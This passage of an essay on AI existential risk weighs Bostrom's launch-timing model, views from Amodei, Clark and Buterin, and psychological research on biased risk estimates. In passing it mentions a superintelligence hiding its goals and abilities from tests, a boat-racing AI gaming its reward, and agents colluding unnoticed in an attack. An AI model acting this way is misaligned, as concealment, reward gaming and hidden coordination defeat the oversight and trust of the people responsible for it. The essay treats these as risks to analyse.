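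Discounting lengthens the delay because it shrinks the value of future centuries but barely reduces the weight given to dying soon. If life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can instead shorten the delay, since waiting postpones the best years. Diminishing returns favour caution only slightly. With an initial risk of 50%, the best launch date under the model in the last row still carries about a 21% chance that everyone will die.

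In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If such a system existed today and had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the best pause would be 1.3 years. If it were five years away and developers could hurry, the best plan would be what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": building it as soon as possible and then pausing for the same 1.3 years.

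The advice to hurry depends on those rates, which are assumptions. They are based on the idea that researchers can find out what is wrong with a powerful AI by studying it. In a criticism of Amodei, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence (one with goals its makers did not intend) might hide both its goals and its intelligence. If so, tests could be least reliable in the months after it is completed.

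Bostrom also writes that if doctors could soon slow ageing by 90% without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before building it, since most people alive today could expect to survive that long. One reader complained that he never estimated how likely such a medical advance was. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said that such progress had been slow.

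### What the calculation leaves out

When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, the most basic objection was that it ignored future generations. One commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might well have died out long ago. Bostrom had already told another commenter that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing.

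Even a modest concern for future people can justify a much longer wait before launch. Another reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the initial risk is 50% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, people who care only about their own lifespans should launch after about nine years, at a risk of 32%. By Bostrom's formula, people willing to give up the 10% could continue research for another 13 years, which would lower the risk to about 16%.

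The calculation also ignores how years of life are distributed among people. In a footnote, Bostrom allows p to mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. As one commenter noticed, the simplest model therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance of extinction and to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous, but the 97% chance of extinction is arguably worse, since the plan's survivors could have descendants.

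Bostrom answered that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies on moral considerations that none of his models include.

He does discuss distribution elsewhere in the paper. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours speed, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait. This assumes that they would get the new treatments. Another commenter doubted that everyone would, and if only the rich got them, the poor would bear the same risk of extinction for much less benefit.

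Häggström's own objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent, an omission he finds shockingly elitist. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar complaint from a commenter by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the odds. He has a point, since working out the odds does not settle who should decide. But the patient risks only one life, while someone who launches superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who would have refused.

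Häggström guesses that the average person would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, though he cites no survey. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He takes this as evidence that old people value living longer. It may also support Häggström's guess, because it suggests that people are reluctant to give up time they already have for something better.

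People also want things for their children. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren, while the young may want to hurry for their parents. That may be true of relatives who are alive now, but it leaves out the wish for children to have their own families one day, or for humanity to continue. When a commenter raised the wish for the world not to end, Bostrom said it belonged in an analysis of existential risk that he had "(lamely) set aside", and warned that he might never write it.

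Bostrom says in the paper that he is not recommending a policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, such as by driving research into secret military programmes. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which an author makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. One commenter predicted that people would quote the paper in that way, and Bostrom admitted that this was plausible. However, his subtitle does limit the paper to existing people, so a reader who quotes the 97% figure as a verdict on AI policy is misusing it.

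### Optimism and fear in the same person

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei wrote that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks could be. He said he worries about the risks largely because they are the only obstacle to a very good future for humanity. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is about those risks and, according to Häggström, covers misaligned AI, misuse, concentrated power, lost jobs and dangers that nobody has foreseen.

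In January Amodei still thought developers had to press on. He argued that stopping was unrealistic, because if one company stopped, others would continue, and if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. In terms of the inequality above, he estimated that the danger was sizeable and r was small. By September he was calling for a slower pace.

Häggström admires Amodei's openness about the danger but thinks he dismisses the most worrying arguments too easily. Amodei wrote that people who do not build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theories turn out wrong. Häggström replies that if laboratory experience shows where the theory of AI takeover fails, Amodei should explain how. The unpredictability that Amodei describes is a reason to doubt confident predictions of doom and safety equally.

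In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (October 2025), Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, compares people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark writes that when people turn on the light and look at modern AI, they find real creatures they do not fully understand. He calls himself a technological optimist because he expects the technology to keep improving as companies spend more on it, and he is afraid for the same reason.

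One of Clark's examples is a boat-racing game from his time at OpenAI. Researchers trained an AI to maximise its score, and instead of finishing the race, it steered the boat in circles, crashing and catching fire, because it could collect points that way. Clark fears that much more capable systems will pursue the wrong goal just as persistently while helping to design their successors. He wants companies to share more information and listen to the public's worries. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded by accusing Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation.

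Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to accelerate technology selectively. He wrote *My techno-optimism* in November 2023 in response to Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees that technology has done far more good than harm and that delay is harmful, but he considers AI fundamentally different from other technologies because it could become a new species more intelligent than humans. His programme, d/acc, favours technologies that make defence easier than attack. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

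Buterin's examples of defensive technology include vaccines, better indoor air filters, secure software, and tools that help people check what they read. These would help against human attackers as well as dangerous AI, so an optimist and a pessimist could both support them without agreeing on p(doom). But general-purpose AI isn't purely defensive, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them.

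In a follow-up in January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if superintelligence arrived before the defences were ready. He suggested making the developers, owners and users of AI legally liable for the harm it does. If liability proved too weak, he favoured preparing the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Few accelerationists would accept such a measure, but it follows from caring about progress and believing that one particular technology could end that progress.

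### Whether both camps share an ancestry

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that accelerationists and pessimists have so much in common because they come from the same intellectual tradition. *The TESCREAL bundle*, their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, lists seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome present human limits. Several of the others also envision superintelligence, space settlement or vast numbers of future people. Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the pursuit of human-level AI continues the eugenic aim of "improving" humanity.

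These movements share personal connections as well as ideas. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a prominent eugenicist. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part in the extropians' email list in the 1990s, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, met their early investor Peter Thiel through a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. Bostrom's figure of 100 trillion lives a second and the e/acc hope of spreading intelligence to the stars are clearly related.

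Torres and Gebru were already using the label in public in 2023, when James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh compared it to a conspiracy theory because it makes loosely connected groups look like a single movement. Hughes and Sennesh also complained that it leaves out the many transhumanists on the political left. The label does join people with very different aims. Many effective altruists fund malaria nets or animal welfare and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Hinton and Bengio came to fear AI after decades of building neural networks, and their warnings do not depend on plans to settle other galaxies.

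Shared intellectual origins could explain why the two camps expect AI to be so powerful and write about it in terms of extinction or utopia. But people from the same email list, who had much the same hopes, came to disagree about whether superintelligence would kill them, and shared origins cannot explain that disagreement.

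## How moral commitment and self-interest can change a risk estimate

A moral belief can change what someone wants done about AI without changing how dangerous they think it is. Two people can read the evidence correctly, agree on a p(doom) of 5%, and still disagree about a slowdown because one thinks holding back technology is a serious wrong and the other gives moral weight to all future generations.

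Believing that AI should be accelerated, or that superintelligence should be banned, has no bearing on the probability of disaster, but either belief gives a person a motive to move their estimate. An accelerationist with a p(doom) of 5% has to defend a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, which is much harder than defending one in a thousand. Someone who wants superintelligence banned has an easier case at 50% than at 5%. Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach, and people who do it usually believe what they say.

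### Liking and disliking a technology

Risks and benefits probably go together to some extent, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. But people see riskier things as less beneficial. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both risk and benefit by how much they like a thing overall. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic.

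In the main test, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each text described only risks or only benefits, as either high or low. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention any benefits.

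The effect was less consistent than these averages suggest. The texts moved the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%. Still, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two larger studies that again found a strong negative relationship between judged risks and benefits.

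People also seem to rely on their feelings more when they are in a hurry. In another experiment by Finucane and colleagues, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to pesticides. Across students, the average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for those who had about five seconds per item and −0.12 for those with no time limit.

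If technologists think in this way, an investor who reads that AI has helped to find a new drug may come to believe that AI is safer. But a model's skill at chemistry is no evidence that people can control it, and the same skill might help someone make a poison. A person who dislikes AI companies could make the opposite mistake and judge their products both useless and dangerous. Both can be true when the danger comes from relying on a bad product, such as when a hospital trusts an AI's faulty diagnosis, but a system too weak to do useful work is unlikely to take over the world.

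AI researchers only partly fit the pattern, since many researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones also took extremely bad outcomes seriously. Researchers who like AI more may still give somewhat lower risk estimates than their colleagues.

### Right acts and good results

A moral judgement can change more specific beliefs, such as whether a policy would work. The psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto surveyed people about the death penalty, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching schoolchildren about condoms. Participants first said how right or wrong each policy was, whatever its effects, and then estimated its costs and benefits. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, reports that on all four issues, the more wrong people thought a policy was in itself, the more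 costs and the fewer benefits they expected. Few held a mixed view, such as that the death penalty is wrong but prevents murders. The 1,567 respondents were visitors to another psychologist's website, according to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, so the sample was large but self-selected.

This correlation may arise because people oppose the death penalty when they think it doesn't work. To test whether moral views also affect factual beliefs, Liu and Ditto had people read an essay for or against the death penalty. Both essays discussed only whether it was right in itself, not its consequences. People who read the essay against it came to think it more wrong, and to expect more executions of innocent people and less effect on crime. The essay in favour had the opposite effects.

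Liu and colleagues explain this as a search for moral coherence. People are uncomfortable thinking that the right act has bad results, and since moral intuitions are hard to change, they adjust their beliefs about the results. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto add a social stage, in which the people around someone reinforce that person's adjusted beliefs.

Liu and Ditto asked participants about a runaway trolley that would kill several people unless someone pushed a large man off a footbridge into its path. Those who thought it wrong to push him also thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley. Technologists may judge a pause in AI development similarly. Someone who believes that slowing AI is a form of murder may be quick to conclude that a pause would fail anyway, because China would race ahead. Someone who thinks it wrong to gamble with people's lives without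 their consent may overrate both the danger of AI and the chance that a treaty would hold.

A person who admits that their own policy has a serious cost resists this pressure. An accelerationist might say that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that companies should build it anyway. A pessimist might say that a pause is right even though millions of people would die waiting for cures. Both views are harder to live with than the usual ones, which is some evidence that people didn't choose them for comfort.

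### AI as a moral issue

For some people, opposition to AI has become a moral conviction. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, reports four studies of this change. The researchers first analysed American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, which moralised AI about as much as genetically modified food and vaccines. This moralisation surged after the launch of major applications such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

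They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Few participants opposed AI outright, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. A single general moral attitude explained people's answers better than separate judgements about the risks and benefits of each use. Some participants later took part in a grading task in which using AI could benefit them. Those whose moralisation scores were one standard deviation higher used it 42% less.

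Opponents who would not change their minds may still be reasonable. Someone who objects that companies trained AI on artists' work without permission has no reason to drop the objection because the pictures turn out well. The surveys also covered everyday applications rather than extinction. They are relevant to p(doom) only if people who moralise AI adjust their factual beliefs as Liu and Ditto's participants did, which seems likely but is an inference.

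Convinced opponents are also a minority. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory produced the paper, stresses this in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). Inzlicht has his own view of AI, which he described as "normal technology" despite "all the hype and doom" in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026). A reader who fears AI might wonder whether a laboratory with the opposite view would have concentrated on enthusiasts instead.

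Researchers could ask enthusiasts whether they would still want to accelerate AI if it proved harmful. Someone who wants to follow the "will of the universe" might well say yes. Andreessen also makes a moral claim when he describes deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder. A person who accepts that claim has as much reason to resist bad news about AI as a convinced opponent has to resist good news.

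### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

People can also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the usual remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this on US Republicans and Democrats. In one experiment, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century and then evaluated a policy for dealing with the warming.

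When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats. But in an experiment about violent break-ins, supporters of gun control played down the problem when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

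The samples were small, with 120 to 188 people per experiment, and the researchers said larger ones would give a clearer picture. Comparing the two climate policies also cannot show whether the tax lowered Republicans' belief in the warming or the free-market policy raised it. Part of the effect may even be reasonable suspicion that someone who warns of warming while proposing a tax wanted the tax all along.

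Most well-known remedies for AI risk, such as licences, pauses and treaties, involve governments. A technologist who distrusts governments therefore has a motive unrelated to AI for doubting the risk. If solution aversion affects their estimate, they should take the danger more seriously when the remedy is the kind of defensive technology that Buterin proposes. Researchers could easily test this by giving engineers the same evidence of danger with different remedies.

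Pessimists also face a problem whose proposed remedy they dislike, since accelerationists want to prevent deaths from disease by building AI faster. Someone who finds that frightening may be too quick to dismiss the promised cures as hype.

Conversely, people might find it easier to believe in a problem when they already want the remedy. Texas Public Radio reports that in September 2026 the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders jointly called for strict limits on AI. Bannon objects to the technology industry's political power, and a socialist has reason to want more control over large corporations. Both might want to restrain AI companies even if the technology were safe, though that does not show that either man overestimates the danger.

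### A stake in the answer

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff studied how a stake in a dispute affects people's predictions. They gave 98 business students the same 27-page file on a lawsuit in which the plaintiff claimed $100,000 after a collision between a car and a motorcycle. They paired the students and randomly assigned one in each pair to the plaintiff's side and the other to the defendant's. Before negotiating a settlement, each student guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded.

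The students' rewards depended on how well their side did, but they also earned something for an accurate guess, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Even so, in the 26 pairs that received no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants'. The actual award was $30,560. In the other 23 pairs, the researchers first asked both students to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap in these pairs was $4,676, too small to distinguish from chance. Only 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

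In earlier work, two of the researchers had only told people about the bias, which did not reduce it. Those warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. The same pattern is familiar from the public argument about AI.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes self-serving bias to selective evaluation of information. In a lawsuit, each side gives more weight to the evidence that helps it. In the same way, an optimist about AI risk can stress that nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, while a pessimist can stress that the agents worked together without alerting anyone.

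People can become biased even when they have no money at stake. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article about settling lawsuits, describes a study that randomly assigned law students to a side in a mock appeal. The students came to think that both the evidence and the moral arguments strongly favoured their side. The article also cites a finding that psychological experts gave criminal defendants higher risk scores when they believed the prosecution, rather than the defence, had hired them. Of the experiments, this one is closest to the case of AI because the experts were estimating a danger.

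Financial interests may bias estimates of AI risk less than critics of the industry suppose. The working-paper version of *Motivated political reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2025) describes an experiment with a representative sample of 1,500 Americans, in which moral values shifted participants' factual beliefs but financial incentives to distort those beliefs did not. A payment in an online experiment is hardly comparable to shares worth millions, so the result does not rule out bias among investors. But it suggests that technologists' values may influence their risk estimates at least as much as their shares do.

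A safety researcher who holds shares in an AI company has reasons to favor both lower and higher risk estimates, because the shares gain value when people are reassured about AI risk and the job depends on people being concerned about it. Knowing who pays the researcher is therefore not enough to predict which way their estimate will lean.

### From students to technologists

These experiments mostly tested students and members of the American public, and none tested people who build, fund or study AI. The studies of moralisation do concern AI, but they also sampled the public. Applying any of these results to engineers and investors is therefore an extrapolation. The closest thing to direct evidence is that AI experts who want human-level AI soon also tend to trust that people could switch it off, but this correlation doesn't show which view came first.

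Professional experience doesn't seem to protect people much from self-serving bias. Babcock and colleagues cite studies suggesting that experienced trial lawyers and people who negotiate teachers' contracts have the same bias as students. They argue that experience would help only if people repeatedly saw their predictions fail and blamed their own judgement rather than an unfair judge. People who predict whether AI will cause a catastrophe get hardly any feedback of this kind.

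There are also reasons to expect the affect heuristic to be weaker among specialists. It had less influence on students who could take their time, and many AI researchers have thought about the subject for years. They also know far more about AI than the Oregon students probably knew about nuclear power, so a single paragraph should move them less. The heuristic probably matters more for an investor who follows AI through headlines. The self-serving bias is more worrying for specialists, because it appeared in people who had just studied a long file.

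A gap of about $22,000 is large in a dispute over $100,000, but estimates of p(doom) range from near 0% to near 100%. Biases as large as those in the experiments could move the estimates of two people with similar evidence some distance apart, but they would have to be much stronger, or build up over many years, to produce the whole range.

### Accusations of self-interest

Each side in the AI debate accuses the other of letting money shape its views. Critics of the accelerationists point out that Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies and that Brockman runs one. Their political fund, Leading the Future, campaigns against candidates who want regulation, according to Texas Public Radio. It is a super PAC, which can legally spend unlimited sums on US election campaigns as long as it acts independently of the candidates.

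Andreessen made the opposite accusation in his June 2023 essay on AI, using the economists' phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds and bootleggers made money from it. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe AI is dangerous, while the bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation shut out their competitors. He added that some apparent Baptists are bootleggers, because they receive salaries or grants for spreading alarm.

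The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz makes a similar charge in Big Think's *Technology expert tells us why the AI “doomer” narrative is all wrong*. He argues that large companies back new rules because they have compliance departments and their smaller rivals do not. He also says that fear sells, which would give news organisations a financial reason to publicise the most alarming predictions.

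Kantrowitz is right that rules can protect large companies, since complying is a greater burden for small ones. But protecting large companies is a more plausible motive for some pessimists than for others. Hinton and Coxon both gave up jobs at large AI companies, and neither has an obvious financial interest in rules that would protect those companies. Andreessen has a commercial reason to object to such rules, because venture capital firms like his make much of their money from young companies.

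Critics can also too easily find a selfish motive for anything a company says. When Anthropic warns that AI is dangerous, they can say it wants to burden its rivals or impress investors with the power of its product. If Anthropic called AI safe, they could say it was protecting its sales. Since self-interest could explain either statement, it gives no reason to believe one over the other.

These accusations are mostly about what people say and do in public, which may differ from what they think. A bootlegger in Andreessen's sense doesn't have to believe in the danger, whereas the plaintiffs in the lawsuit experiment actually expected larger awards. A donation to Leading the Future shows that the donor wants light regulation, which someone could want with a p(doom) of zero or 10%. Whether a selfish motive counts against a sincere belief is a separate question.

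### Who takes which job

Different groups of technologists could have very different risk estimates even if their jobs didn't affect their views, because people who think AI is safe are more likely to build it and people who fear it are more likely to study its dangers.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 computer science graduates are choosing careers. Half have a p(doom) of 1% and half have a p(doom) of 20%, so the average is 10.5%. Of the unworried graduates, 40% build AI and 2% go into safety research. Of the worried ones, 10% build AI and 20% go into safety research. The builders are 200 unworried people and 50 worried ones, with an average p(doom) of 4.8%. The safety researchers are 10 unworried people and 100 worried ones, with an average of 18.3%.

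Resignations can widen the gap. If 20 of the 50 worried builders later resign because of their fears, the average risk estimate among the remaining builders drops to about 3.5%. An outsider might think the company had become more confident about safety, when some of its worried staff had simply left.

Fear can also lead researchers to join AI companies, because some think they can make the systems safer from the inside. People may also choose their jobs according to how powerful they expect AI to become, rather than how safe. Someone who expects little from the technology has less reason to build it or to guard against it. This could help explain why, in interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, researchers at the leading laboratories took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did. It would also explain how one company can employ some of the most hopeful people in the field and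 some of the most frightened.

Selection is easy to confuse with the bias that comes from having a stake. Babcock and colleagues could separate the two because they assigned students to sides at random. Technologists choose whether to work at AI companies, so researchers would have to ask people for their estimates before their first job in AI, ask again some years later, and keep track of those who left.

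## Optimistic and pessimistic bias in judging the future

A technologist with no money, career or cause at stake could still misjudge the danger of AI, because people make systematic mistakes about the future, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Most research on optimism concerns people's own lives and plans, while much of the research on pessimism concerns hazards that threaten everyone.

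### Optimism about one's own life

In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to own a home or live past 80, and less likely to get divorced or develop a drinking problem. Any one student might have been right, but they could not all have had better prospects than the class average.

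People would have to overlook a lot of evidence to keep such beliefs. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) tested how people might do this. During brain scans, nineteen volunteers estimated their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw the average probability for people in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated their own chances again.

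The volunteers learned more from good news than from bad. They lowered their estimate of a risk by about 0.72 points for each percentage point they had overestimated it, but raised it by only about 0.33 points for each point they had underestimated it. They remembered both kinds of news equally well, so forgetting cannot explain the difference.

If technologists treated evidence about AI this way, their estimates would drift downwards. Suppose an engineer with a p(doom) of 20% reads two equally credible reports, one with a risk estimate of 10% and the other with an estimate of 30%. Learning at the volunteers' rates, the engineer would end up at about 18.5% if the reassuring report came first, or 13.7% if the alarming one did. Someone who moved halfway towards each report would end up at 22.5% or 17.5%, so the effect of the order would average out over many reports.

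### Whether the optimism is real

Some of the evidence for unrealistic optimism may come from the way psychologists measured it. Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that people with no bias at all can give answers that look optimistic. A later paper, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrates this with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain get. Imagine that everyone knows their own future and rates their risk from −3 (much lower than the average person's) to +3 (much higher). The 6% who will get the disease choose +3. The other 94% choose −1, a cautious answer given that their true risk is zero. The average is

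0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A psychologist would normally interpret a negative average as optimism, even though everyone answered correctly. The average is negative because the scale is too short for the answers of the unlucky few to balance those of the lucky majority.

If this explanation is right, people should seem pessimistic about rare good events, since most people will miss out on those too. The scores in *Correction* (2017), which reprints the main table from the 2017 paper, largely fit this prediction. Students rated themselves less likely than others to get AIDS (−1.75), but also less likely to marry a millionaire (−1.52) or become nationally known in their profession (−1.26). They rated themselves slightly more likely than others to be injured in a road accident (+0.41). Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, found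 a similar pattern and explained it by self-centred thinking, in which people notice that a rare event is unlikely to happen to them but forget that it is just as unlikely to happen to anyone else.

*Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, a review that Weinstein co-wrote, argues that the criticism mainly applies to studies that compare a group's average answer with "average" risk. Other studies check each person's estimate against that person's own risk. In 2002, Radcliffe and Klein did this for fatal heart attacks and found that 56% of participants were too optimistic about how their risk compared with other people's, 25% were too pessimistic and 19% were accurate.

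Sharot's result was also disputed in 2016 by Punit Shah, Harris, Hahn and two colleagues, who argued that her method could label good news as bad. Someone might put their own risk of robbery at 10% and the average person's at 40%, then learn that the average is 30%. The method counts this as bad news because 30% is more than 10%, but the person has learned that robbery is rarer than they thought. Shah and colleagues also reported that for pleasant events, people learned more from bad news than from good news.

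Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that few trials were mislabelled and that the bias remained after they reclassified them. They attributed the result for pleasant events to a list of mostly rare events, which left people more room to lower their estimates than to raise them. In a new experiment with a balanced list, 142 Americans in their twenties changed their estimates for unpleasant events by an average of 10.66 points after good news and 6.62 after bad. For pleasant events the gap was much smaller, 8.71 against 7.79. But they excluded 56 of the original 200 participants because their answers suggested possible depression, so the averages may overstate how optimistic people generally are.

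The two groups still disagreed several years later. In 2022 Burton, Shah, Harris and Hahn reported a similar asymmetry for neutral events, which would suggest that wishing for good news doesn't cause it. In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023), Garrett and Sharot found no asymmetry when 100 people judged events such as buying laundry detergent. People probably do have some bias towards good news, but it may be smaller than the first experiment suggested.

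The kind of optimism Weinstein described, such as a smoker's hope of being luckier than other smokers, could hardly lower anyone's p(doom), because nobody can be luckier than average in an event that kills everyone. Slow learning from bad news is more relevant because it does not depend on a comparison with other people.

### Confidence in plans and companies

People also tend to expect their own projects to go as planned, even when they know that most similar projects have run late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) give the example of the Sydney Opera House, which was supposed to open in 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. The builders of such projects may deliberately give low estimates to win political approval, so Buehler and colleagues studied people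 with less reason to mislead anyone.

Thirty-seven Canadian psychology students finishing a thesis predicted when they would hand it in. The 33 who handed theirs in before the study ended had predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished even by then. Their predictions were still informative, since those who expected to take longer usually did.

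In the later experiments, people thought mostly about how the task ahead would go and little about earlier ones. They blamed past delays on temporary outside causes, so they saw no reason to expect another. The bias disappeared when Buehler and colleagues had them connect their past experience with the new prediction. Observers who predicted when someone else would finish made the opposite mistake and expected the task to take longer than it did.

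If AI companies misjudged safety research as badly as the students misjudged their theses, work they expected to take a year would take nearly 20 months. A company could also explain each security failure as an unusual error and learn nothing from it for the next plan. But plans to build more powerful systems may also slip. The planning fallacy can therefore make a developer too hopeful about safety, but it can also make the developer expect superintelligence too soon, which would raise its estimate of the risk over the next few years. Outsiders may expect AI to advance more slowly than it will, just as the observers overestimated how long other people's tasks would take.

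Company founders are especially confident. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, analysed answers from 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. 81% of the owners gave their business at least a seven in ten chance of success, and a third were certain it would succeed. The researchers had expected cautious optimism, since many new businesses fail. The owners were less hopeful about other businesses like their own. Those who were poorly prepared were about as confident as those who were well prepared.

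Founders' confidence may partly reflect who starts a business, because people who expect to fail seldom try. This confidence is about commercial success, so a founder can be sure of beating every rival and still think that the technology might kill everyone. It affects safety when founders believe their own company would handle superintelligence better than the others. Suppose the heads of five AI companies each give their own company a 90% chance of building it safely and each rival a 60% chance. They cannot all be right, but each has a reason to try to build it first.

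### Control, dread and bad news

People are more optimistic about risks they think they can control. In *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, a study of more than 8,600 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, participants thought they were less likely than others to catch the virus or fall severely ill with it. This optimism was more than twice as strong for infection as for severe illness (0.80 standard deviations against 0.35). Participants also felt more control over infection, which explained a small part of the difference.

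A lack of control has the opposite effect. In a 1987 article in *Science*, the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly they seemed. Most of these qualities fell into two groups, "dread" and "unknown" risk. Dread risks seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfairly distributed, while unknown risks are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

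College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts on risk ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings corresponded closely to the number of people each hazard killed in a typical year.

AI fits both of Slovic's groups. It is new, even its makers do not fully understand how it works, and it might cause a catastrophe that ordinary people could do nothing to prevent. People would probably find it frightening even if the true risk were low. An engineer who can change the system may feel much more in control of it than someone who reads about it in the news, which could make the engineer too optimistic and the other person too pessimistic.

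But dread can also be a sensible response. Slovic thought that the public's idea of risk included legitimate concerns that experts left out. Yearly deaths are a reasonable guide to the danger of bicycles but a poor guide to the danger of nuclear war or superintelligence, where the worst outcome would happen only once.

Bad events also affect people more strongly than good ones of similar size. Many people would refuse to risk $100 on a coin flip unless they could win about $200. This sensitivity to losses need not distort their estimate of the odds, since they know the coin is fair. Someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains may want to slow AI down at a p(doom) that other people would accept.

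Bad news can still distort estimates by attracting attention. In 2023 Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed thousands of experiments in which the website Upworthy tested different headlines for the same story. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised its click-through rate by 2.3%. If news sites learn from such results, their readers will see more of AI's failures than of its uneventful successes.

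People may also expect the worst so that it hurts less if it happens. In *Bracing for Loss*, Shepperd, Findley-Klein and colleagues (2000) told students that because of a billing error, some of them would receive an extra bill from their university. Only students who were short of money consistently overestimated their chances of getting one. This kind of pessimism fits the fear of losing a job to AI better than the fear of extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to feel disappointed.

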